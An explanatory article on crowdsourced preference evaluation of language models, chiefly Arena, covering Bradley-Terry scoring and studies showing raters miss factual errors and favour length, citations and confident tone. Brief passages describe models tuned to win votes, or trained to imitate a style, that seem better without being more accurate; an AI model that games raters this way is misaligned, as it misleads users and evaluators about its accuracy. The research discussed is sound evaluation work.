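# Human preference as a measure of accuracy, bias and toxicity in crowdsourced evaluation of AI models

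## How do people's votes become a ranking of AI models?

Crowdsourced preference evaluation compares AI models by having large numbers of people choose which of two answers they like better. Researchers and companies use it mostly on large language models, which write replies to a typed request, or prompt, and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A rater is anyone who judges the answers, whether a paid worker, an expert or a volunteer. A preference vote is a rater's choice between two answers to the same prompt. An arena is a public website that collects these votes and uses them to rank models. The largest arena began as Chatbot Arena, became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026.

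Votes do not directly record whether a model is accurate, free of social bias (a systematic difference in how it treats or portrays people of different social groups) or free of toxicity (rude, hateful or demeaning content). People still take a high ranking as a sign of accuracy, and perhaps of the other two qualities as well. Whether the votes measure these qualities indirectly depends on how people vote and how the votes are then processed.

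### Arena's growth

Arena started as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and opened on 24 April 2023. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, published the first ranking in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). It used one week of votes and placed Vicuna-13b, a small open model, first. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes. In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported a total of more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month.

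Since September 2025 Arena has also sold evaluations that draw on human feedback. Its customers include AI developers, the kind of company whose models it ranks. Annualized revenue passed $100 million in June 2026. In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The French government runs its own arena, Compar:IA.

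### One comparison, from prompt to vote

A visitor to Arena types their own prompt, on any subject. Two models answer, and the visitor sees both answers without the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' paper describing the system, lists four possible votes: the first answer is better, the second is better, the two tie, or both are bad. A visitor who cannot decide after one exchange can keep chatting with both models until they can pick a winner.

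The site shows the models' names only after the vote. This keeps a company's reputation from influencing the choice, and for the same reason votes people cast once they know the names do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker, because a chatbot that identifies itself is no longer anonymous. After each vote the site draws two new models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*.

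In *How It Works*, Arena instructs visitors to decide "which answer best fits your needs". It does not ask them to check facts or look out for stereotypes or insults. A conscientious rater may do so anyway, but the vote does not show whether they did. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged part of this in 2024, writing that their study concentrated on how helpful models are and overlooked safety. They thought a parallel mechanism for safety was possible and necessary.

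Outsiders know little about the voters. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, but gave no count. Arena's FAQ now mentions enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, without giving proportions. In the 2024 data, 77% of the conversations were in English. Each record consisted of a conversation and a vote, so it cannot show whether the voter knew the subject well enough to judge the answers.

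One person may vote as often as they like, which allows careless or mischievous voting. To detect it, Chiang and colleagues compared a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tested this method on 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. At the looser of two settings, it caught 21 of the first group and wrongly flagged 8 of the second. Because the method compares each user's votes with other people's, it cannot detect a mistake that most raters share.

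### From votes to scores

A simple count of wins would make a poor ranking, since one model may have met mostly weak opponents and another mostly strong ones. Arena deals with this through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a single score, R, and the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a rater will prefer one model's answer to the other's:

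P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Suppose model A has a score of 1,500 and model B a score of 1,400. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.56. The predicted chance that A wins is therefore 1/1.56, or 64%, so B should still win more than a third of the time. With a lead of 10 points, which may be the gap between neighbours on a leaderboard, the higher model's predicted chance is 51.4%. With a lead of 400 points, it is 91%.

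In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe the scaling as cosmetic. They multiply the raw coefficients by 400 and add 1,000 so that the results fall in the range familiar from chess. Chess players' Elo ratings use the same curve, and Arena used Elo itself until December 2023, when LMSYS replaced it (*Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update*). An Elo rating keeps shifting slightly after every game. The Bradley-Terry calculation uses all the votes at once, regardless of their order, to find the scores under which those votes would have been most probable.

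Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena shows new and leading models more often than others, then reweights the votes so that the uneven exposure does not distort the scores. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it can appear on the leaderboard. LMArena's released code can also add features of the answers to the calculation. The site uses this to produce its "style control" scores, which are adjusted for length and formatting.

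Scores based on a finite number of votes are uncertain, so each comes with a confidence interval, a range of plausible values. Since November 2025 Arena has used these intervals to publish a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals do not lie entirely below its own. If a model's interval runs from 1,480 to 1,490, a rival at 1,495 to 1,505 is ahead of it, while a rival at 1,485 to 1,495 may be ahead or behind. Arena treats two models as tied when their rank spreads overlap. The intervals show how much the scores might change with a different sample of votes. They do not account for the possibility that raters as a group favour the wrong answers, and collecting more votes would narrow the intervals without correcting that problem.

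The scores are also purely relative. Adding 50 points to every model's score would leave each prediction the same, so the data cannot determine an absolute level. If all models became less truthful to the same degree, and raters noticed it equally in all of them, the ranking would not change. The "both are bad" button does little to help, because a vote counted as a tie can only draw the two models' scores closer together and cannot lower both.

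### Is one number enough?

The formula makes the strong assumption that one number per model can account for every match-up, on every subject. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of their match-ups, even if nobody has ever compared A with C.

How two models compare depends on the subject. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model of the time, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations. A single score combines results across subjects in proportion to how often visitors ask about each. Someone who wants a model for medical questions therefore sees how it does on Arena's whole mixture of poems, code and travel plans, rather than on medicine.

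A subtler failure arises because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer, a principle the psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out in 1959 as his choice axiom. Economists and psychologists have long known that the axiom breaks down for near-copies. Two sizes of the same AI model share most of their strengths and quirks, so a rater compares them on the few details where they differ, and the better one wins more often than its general appeal would suggest. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests for this failure in 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024.

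In Arena's data, votes between related models are more lopsided than the models' scores predict. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against the same other opponents implied that it would win 60.3%. Votes between two versions of one model were as lopsided as if the gap in their scores were 1.37 times its actual size. The ratio was 1.26 for two sizes of one generation and 1.12 for models of different generations from the same company. A smaller set of votes from 2025 shows the same tendency, but its separate estimates are barely distinguishable from no effect.

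Yet the order of the models hardly changes, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and these largely determine the scores. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the similarity between related models, scores moved by 2.2 points on average, none moved by more than 8, and no two related models swapped places. The problem is therefore minor for a reader of the leaderboard, but it matters to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. Direct votes between the two versions would give the company a better answer than the scores do. The analysis supports the ranks as a summary of what raters preferred, but it did not test whether the preferred answers were true.

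### Votes, marks and paid raters

Chiang and colleagues chose votes over absolute scores, such as marks from 1 to 5, because it is hard to make many strangers apply the same standard. A generous rater might give two answers a 5 and a 4, while a strict one might give the same answers a 3 and a 2. Both prefer the same answer, so their votes would agree even though their marks differ. Voting also takes less effort than scoring, which matters on a site that depends on raters' goodwill.

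But a vote records less than a mark does. The strict rater's 2 may have meant that the worse answer was unacceptable, which a vote can't show. Nor does a vote distinguish a slight preference from a strong one, though some systems compromise. NVIDIA's arena software, for instance, lets people say that they "strongly prefer" an answer. Marks have a further advantage for studying accuracy or harm, because a researcher can ask for a separate mark on each quality. With a single overall vote, each rater decides privately how much a factual slip should weigh against a clear explanation.

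A company that hires raters, rather than relying on volunteers as Arena does, chooses who they are, gives them written instructions, and can have them all judge the same prompts to see where they disagree. It can also hire experts. According to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile of Arena for investors, the firm Mercor charges AI developers $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to grade answers. Checking facts is also slow, and graduate students who compared pairs of answers for Chiang and colleagues, using a search engine to verify the facts, took three to five minutes per pair. Unlike many hired raters, Arena's volunteers wrote the prompt themselves, so they know what they wanted and can judge well whether an answer suits them. Having written the prompt is weaker evidence that they can judge whether the answer is true, since people often ask a question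 because they don't know the answer.

### What a vote stands in for

A preference vote records that one person, on one occasion, liked one answer better than another. That the winning model is more accurate or safer is an inference from many such votes. Chiang and colleagues separate tests of AI models that rely on human preference from tests that rely on ground truth, meaning answers known to be correct whatever raters think of them, and they put Arena in the first group. The Next Web (2026) likewise reported that Arena measures whether people prefer an answer rather than whether it is factually correct. NVIDIA advises users of its arena software to choose a different tool when they have a ground truth and a way of scoring against it. Arena has begun to measure factuality (whether the checkable claims in an answer are true) separately from preference.

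People who use votes to judge accuracy are relying on a proxy, an easy measurement that stands in for a hard one. Body temperature, for example, is a proxy for infection. It is quick and cheap to measure, and fever often accompanies infection, but some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes. A doctor can use the reading well by knowing how often it misleads, and in which patients. Preference votes are attractive as a proxy because many of the things people ask a chatbot have no answer key. Their weakness is that people can like an answer for many reasons besides its accuracy.

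A proxy can also get worse through use. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of Arena, begins with the economist Charles Goodhart's remark that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. In Arena's case, the worry is that votes might track accuracy reasonably well among models that nobody had tuned to win votes, but less well once winning them becomes a commercial aim.

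Even without such tuning, a vote reflects an error only if the voter notices it and gives it enough weight. Suppose a visitor asks when the Suez Canal opened. One answer correctly gives 1869 in a single sentence. The other gives 1859, the year digging began, and adds a pleasant paragraph about Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French diplomat behind the project. The visitor will choose the first answer for its accuracy only if they know the date or look it up, and then care more about the ten-year error than about the extra paragraph.

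## Do raters notice when an answer is wrong?

Raters miss many errors, even when they are paid to check facts. How many they miss depends on what they know, how long they spend and what evidence they have.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured how well ordinary people judge accuracy when it is their only concern. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. They asked 475 online workers to judge whether the sentences were accurate, and let them search the web. The workers' verdicts matched those of a more careful set of raters 75.1% of the time. The rest included verdicts of "can't confidently assess", which the researchers counted as incorrect. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence, from an average of 5.5 workers, raised agreement with the careful raters to 80.6%.

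Arena visitors have a harder job because they compare two whole answers. Usually nobody else votes on the same pair, so there is no majority to correct a mistake.

### Why errors slip through

Jain and colleagues' workers checked only about 25 sentences an hour, so two ten-sentence answers would take them 48 minutes. Computer code can take longer. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) had contractors review programming answers containing planted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python programming and could run the code and consult manuals. They typically spent about 50 minutes on one answer, which few volunteers would do before voting. Language models still caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the brevity of the contractors' reviews,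 then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

Seeing two answers side by side helps a little when a rater doesn't already know the correct one. A contradiction between them shows that at least one is wrong, though not which one. If both models make the same mistake, the comparison gives the rater no warning.

The quality of the writing also reveals little about whether an answer is correct. People often write clumsily about things they barely understand, which can warn a reader, but language models write smoothly whether or not they have the facts right. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) found that 98% of the code examples in ChatGPT's answers to programmers' questions had correct syntax, though many had faulty logic. Human answers were more casual and more often warned of side effects.

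Errors can look reasonable. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked a sample of chatbot conversations and found invented book titles alongside the names of real authors, as well as figures that were only slightly off. A rater would have to suspect that such a detail was wrong before looking it up.

### Planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, created answers with deliberate errors so that they would know in advance which were wrong. They chose 40 questions that needed no special expertise and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write twelve kinds of answer to each. Some answers were correct, while others had one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones. The rest had no factual errors but contained spelling or grammar mistakes. Each of these types came in versions of about 100 and about 50 words. Wu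 and Aji edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed its instructions.

The major errors were obvious. One answer to a question about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", supposedly a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji recruited 377 crowd workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers chose the better of two answers or called a tie, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Twenty "experts" judged a sample of 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. These experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not necessarily specialists in the subjects of the questions. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo scores, starting every kind of answer at 1,000.

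| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1,074 | 1,137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1,025 | 892 |
| Bad grammar, no factual errors, about 100 words | 1,015 | 1,108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1,029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

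Under the Elo formula, the crowd's scores imply that a long correct answer would beat a long one with several major errors only 59% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, compared with 83% under the experts' scores. The crowd even rated the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones, with an implied win rate of 58%, whereas the experts rated the short correct answers much higher.

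Careless clicking could explain part of this, because random votes pull every score towards 1,000, but it would not make long false answers score higher than short true ones. These workers evidently gave length more weight than accuracy, or failed to notice the inaccuracies. Wu and Aji point out that level of detail was one of the judging criteria, so some preference for longer answers is unsurprising.

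They also report that judges treat factual errors more leniently than bad grammar, but the evidence that human raters do this is weak. The crowd's scores for long answers with these two flaws differ by ten points, which means the crowd was about equally likely to prefer either kind, while the experts strongly preferred answers with bad grammar to those with major factual errors. The experts' scores are rough, since some kinds of answer appeared in only about 28 of their comparisons.

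### Mistakes that models made unprompted

Kabir and colleagues studied naturally occurring errors. They took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and put them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Checking by hand, they found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. Twelve programmers then compared some of these answers with human answers from the website, producing 56 pairs of ratings.

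In the version of the study published in 2024, the programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. They failed to recognise incorrect answers in 39% of cases, even though all twelve ran code or tested part of a solution from at least one answer, and seven looked up terms they did not know. They had the most trouble when checking an answer meant running a program or reading long documentation.

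The 77% figure depends on how many of the ChatGPT answers in the exercise were wrong to begin with, so it does not mean that the programmers preferred wrong answers. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers higher for correctness, 4.41 on average against 3.21. However, they also correctly identified the machine's answer about 81% of the time, and some may have marked ChatGPT down for that reason. That would be less likely in a blind vote between two chatbots.

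When Kabir and colleagues asked their twelve participants why they had believed wrong answers, seven mentioned ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching errors in answers about it, but with so few participants they could easily have missed one.

Crowdworkers also overrated models trained to imitate ChatGPT. In 2023, many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to copy its abilities cheaply. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built several such models for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They had 71 crowdworkers compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without telling them which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

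The researchers were surprised and turned to tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, their larger model scored 20 before the imitation training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The training had changed the model's style. By GPT-4's assessment, the share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the imitation model. One of the imitation model's answers, about two methods of machine learning, had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

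The crowdworkers did not judge the Natural Questions answers, though, so the two results don't show how many errors they overlooked. A model may give sensible advice on most of the 255 prompts and still do badly at trivia. The workers' ratings also reflected some real differences in ability, since they tended to prefer imitation models built on larger base models, which were also more accurate. Still, imitation training made models that had often failed to follow instructions seem to rival ChatGPT, without adding to their knowledge. Anyone relying only on the ratings would have concluded that the gap in knowledge had nearly closed.

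### Errors in everyday voting

Chatbots that search the web cite their sources, which should make their answers easier to check. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on such systems through Chatbot Arena's website between March and May 2025. They added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model and found a positive coefficient of 0.21 for the number of citations, meaning that answers with more citations tended to win.

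The researchers then tested whether the content of the cited pages mattered. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model split the answers into separate claims and compare each claim with the page cited for it. Citations to irrelevant pages were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 respectively. For pages that contradicted the claim, they found no significant association in either direction.

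The obvious explanation is that few voters open the links, but the researchers stress that their analysis is correlational, so it cannot confirm this. An answer with more citations may also make more claims, and voters may like it for that reason. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show voters the same answer with different citations.

Miroyan and colleagues also found a sign that voters respond to something closer to accuracy. In the ordinary text arena, they compared a Gemini model with web search to the same model without it, and hid the citations. Neither version had a significant lead over all 544 votes, but voters significantly preferred the version with search on requests to look up a fact. Since voters saw no citations, they must have been reacting to the answers themselves. They may have recognised better information, or simply liked the more precise dates,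 names and figures that a search supplies.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale fact-checked a small sample of 50 random conversations from PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the replies. If they couldn't find a reputable source for a claim within 30 minutes, they treated it as probably unsubstantiated. Only 12 of the conversations involved factual claims, and they found at least one error in 9 of those. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes.

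Two cases are too few to give a rate, and the chatbots were much weaker than today's. The other 38 conversations also matter, because most people in the sample wanted things like recipes or travel suggestions, or to discuss feelings, politics or morals. Even careful votes on such conversations could provide little evidence about factual accuracy. Yet when PRISM's participants described how an AI system should behave, 49% asked for truthfulness, more than asked for anything else. They often had no chance to act on that preference when choosing between two replies.

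Two users in the sample show how much depends on the individual rater. One, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until they caught it inventing something. The other asked whether COVID vaccines were safe, received factually correct replies and considered them propaganda. More time or a better search engine might not have changed that person's vote.

Surge AI, which sells expert ratings of AI models, reached a much harsher verdict. It examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of these, the winning answer equated a 9-inch round cake pan with a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches, so a cook who trusted the answer could make nearly twice as much batter as the round pan holds. In another, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

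The examples are persuasive, but the 52% figure is hard to interpret. Surge doesn't say how it selected the votes, who reviewed them or how it handled ties. A reviewer can also disagree with a vote without finding a factual error, since many prompts are matters of taste. And Surge stands to gain if AI developers stop trusting volunteers and hire experts instead.

Miroyan and colleagues ran a similar check with a clearer method. Three experts judged 100 Search Arena conversations and, excluding ties, agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is more reassuring than Surge's figure, but the experts still disagreed with nearly a third of the votes. Some of those disagreements don't count against the voters, because they knew what they meant by their prompts and the experts had to guess.

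### What helps raters find errors

The comics expert and Wu and Aji's more educated raters suggest that expertise helps, but OpenAI's contractors missed bugs despite years of programming experience and most of an hour spent on each answer. Wu and Aji also tried asking about accuracy separately, but it made little difference to the crowd. Judging accuracy alone, crowdworkers gave short correct answers a score of 963 and short answers with several major errors 955. They failed to pick out the errors even then, so caring more about other qualities doesn't fully explain their ratings.

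The same change did help GPT-4 as a judge. When asked for an overall verdict, it scored long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones (1,206 to 1,096). When asked to judge accuracy alone, it scored the short correct answers higher (1,158 to 993). Its overall verdicts had apparently reflected the weight it gave to detail.

To give raters evidence, Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that breaks a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. Alone, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of unaided workers was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to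 people and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested ten ways of showing the fact-checker's work to raters judging the difficult sentences. Showing only search results and quotations, which left raters to reach their own conclusions, worked best and brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. When raters also saw the fact-checker's verdict and its confidence, they relied on it too much, even when it was wrong.

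Telling people where an error lies has a larger effect, if the warning is right. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 90 people whose work involved data analysis. Each judged ten statements about visits to an online shop, four of them false. One false statement put visits from the United States at more than 2,000 times those from Colombia, when the true ratio was 1,844. A third of the participants saw only the statements, a third also saw the computer code behind them, and a third also saw the steps of each calculation in plain form, with any inconsistency in red. All participants rated accuracy from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

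| What participants saw | Average rating of true statements | Average rating of false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | +1.11 | +1.63 |
| Statements and code | +2.40 | +0.03 |
| Statements and calculation steps, errors in red | +2.79 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the statements rated the false ones slightly higher than the true ones, which is understandable because they had nothing to check them against. People who also saw the code were undecided about the false statements. One of them wrote that the chatbot seemed reliable because the facts "mostly matched the code outputs".

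The red marks produced by far the clearest judgments, but the software had already found the errors. The experiment therefore showed that people heeded correct warnings. It included no errors that the software had missed. An unmarked false statement with a tidy calculation beside it might well win more trust than it would alone. Law and colleagues add that they measured how accurate the statements seemed, not whether people then made better decisions.

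A written critique points to a supposed error and gives a reason that the rater can examine. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write such critiques. To test it on known errors, they paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe them. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than human reviewers did. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred critiques by language models to human ones in 63% of cases.

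The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When the critic flagged a problem, a human reviewed the answer with the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

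That comparison overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgment, because the critic had first picked out suspicious answers, while the 6% refers to "flawless" answers in general. The critic did lead reviewers to serious problems that the first rater had missed, but it also raised many false alarms, since most of its objections did not lead to a substantially lower rating. In the tests on code, CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did, and the settings that made it catch more real bugs also made it report more imaginary ones. Contractors working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. They did so partly by deleting some of its comments, which requires raters to distinguish real bugs from plausible but false reports.

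Help that works for new raters may make experienced ones less accurate. As the raters in Jain and colleagues' study improved with practice, search results and quotations no longer made them more accurate, and help that steered them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

Letting people do their own research doesn't reliably help them notice wrong answers either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged a model's answers, knowing that it was usually, but not always, right. After researching online, participants grew more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who expects an answer to be right may look for support and stop once they find it. Showing people arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong, but none of the simple aids in the two studies improved accuracy overall.

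The researchers also re-examined data from an earlier study that had found more promising results for such aids. They concluded that those results were probably due in part to human judges having information the models lacked. As models learn more, fewer raters will have that advantage.

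## Why does a confident answer pass for a correct one?

Raters who can't check an answer judge it by other signs, and one of the easiest to notice is how sure it sounds. Assertiveness is the confidence of an answer's wording, whether or not the answer is correct. "The Suez Canal opened in 1859" and "I think the Suez Canal opened in 1859, but I'm not certain" make the same false claim, but the first is more assertive. A firm tone, like smooth writing, is a weaker sign of knowledge in a language model than in a person.

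Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether assertiveness misleads raters. Two of the three worked at Cohere, and the experiment included Cohere's own language models.

### What an overall score reflects

The researchers first studied what an overall rating depends on. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error: factual mistakes, misrepresenting the request, self-contradiction, irrelevance, wrong formatting, refusing a reasonable request, repetition, bad grammar, harmful content, and posing as a person or offering to do things a chatbot can't do. The researchers told them to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. A second group never saw this list and rated each text from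 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

To connect the two sets of judgments, Hosking and colleagues used a method called Lasso regression. Like any linear regression, it predicts a text's score by starting from a base value and subtracting a weight for each error present:

predicted score = base − (w₁ × refusal) − (w₂ × factual error) − …

Each error counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't, so a weight of 0.5 would mean the error lowers the score by half a point. An ordinary regression picks the weights that bring the predictions closest to the real scores. The Lasso adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, so an error type that barely improves the predictions gets a weight of exactly zero.

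Six of the ten error types had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller ones. The Lasso penalty affects rare errors most, but crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4% to 8% of the texts from each source, compared with at most 3% for refusals. The four types with zero weight were the rarest, so their weights are not evidence that raters tolerate, for instance, harmful content.

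A low weight for factual errors could mean that the second group didn't notice them, or noticed and didn't much mind. It could also reflect mistakes by the first group. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement), and unreliable marks make any link with the scores look weaker than it is.

The attention checks also suggested that the error marks were unreliable. For these checks, the researchers included some answers that a model had written to a different prompt. Such answers are irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge truth regardless of the request. Crowdworkers still marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than other answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of the whole answer, which then influences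 their judgment of each part.

### The same models, told to sound surer

For the second experiment, the researchers generated 1,500 new answers and varied the style with instructions that raters couldn't see. For some answers, they told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". For others, they told it to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well, to use simple language, or to use complex language. The rest had no extra instruction. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex the language was.

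The instructions might have changed how many mistakes the models really made, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 answers for each error type themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers with an error. It leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers without an instruction to 24% when models had to sound uncertain.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents request: crowd | Misrepresents request: researchers |
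|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

In answers written without a style instruction, the crowd marked about one factual error for every five that the researchers found. It marked one for every eleven in authoritative answers and more than one for every two in uncertain answers. The crowd thought the authoritative answers were the most accurate of the three, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in them as in the uncertain ones. The crowd's estimates of factual errors stayed close to 5% regardless of the answers' complexity.

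Assertive answers were also rated higher for quality. The correlation between assertiveness and quality ratings was 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between complexity and quality ratings was 0.53. Answers written to sound uncertain were rated lowest for quality.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

The researchers counted the "real" errors themselves. They knew what they hoped to find, and they could not read an answer without noticing its tone. If they searched confident answers more suspiciously, they would have widened the gap. Their sample was also small, with 300 answers spread over the five versions, or about 60 each. The figures of 12.5% and 24.6% therefore correspond to roughly 6 and 14 wrong answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

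The crowd's figures are firmer because they come from all 1,500 answers. If tone had no effect on raters, authoritative answers would have to contain less than a third as many factual errors as uncertain ones. The researchers' rough count suggests that they contained more. The experiment is therefore good evidence that assertiveness hides errors from raters, but weaker evidence of how many it hides.

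The study by Hosking and colleagues gives less support to the idea that assertiveness wins raters' approval undeservedly, because telling models how certain to sound changed more than their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one of Cohere's models, told to sound uncertain, replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. A rater who marks that down is penalising an unhelpful answer. The uncertain answers also tended to be shorter, which helps explain why they contained fewer errors. The correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality ratings is also hard to interpret, because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a persuasive answer may just be a good one. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which causes the other.

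The numbers in the table come from 2023 models, which made many more mistakes than current ones. People may well still trust a firm tone, however.

Raters have some reason to trust a confident tone. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from 2023 on 284 multiple-choice questions, using a variety of prompts, many of which asked the model to state its certainty. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's…", and 25% expected from guessing. A rater who preferred the confident answers would have done better than one who ignored tone, but would still have accepted a wrong answer nearly half the time.

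### A dislike of hedging

Raters seem to dislike doubt more than they like certainty. Zhou and colleagues examined four public datasets of preference judgments that developers had used for training. Expressions of certainty were slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Hedges were also more common in rejected answers, by a wider margin (5.02% against 4.47%). In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged answers 8% less often than answers with expressions of certainty, and 9% less often than plain statements with neither.

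Raters therefore didn't favor answers that said "I'm 100% certain", but they did mark down answers that said "I'm not sure". The differences are small, and part of the penalty may be deserved, since a model that hedges is more likely to be wrong. These datasets contain ordinary answers that differ in many ways, so we can't tell from them how raters would treat the same answer with and without a hedge.

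The same researchers ran a small experiment on how people read plain statements. They asked 25 participants to imagine a game about capital cities with an AI helper. Participants saw only the opening words of the helper's answer, such as "I think it's…", and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on the helper nearly 90% of the time when its answer expressed certainty, and just as often when the answer was a plain statement. When the answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

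Chatbots normally state their answers plainly, without saying how sure they are. Unless prompted to, the nine models expressed certainty or doubt in only about 5% of their answers. When a rater votes between two plainly stated answers, both sound certain, so their tone doesn't help the rater pick the true one.

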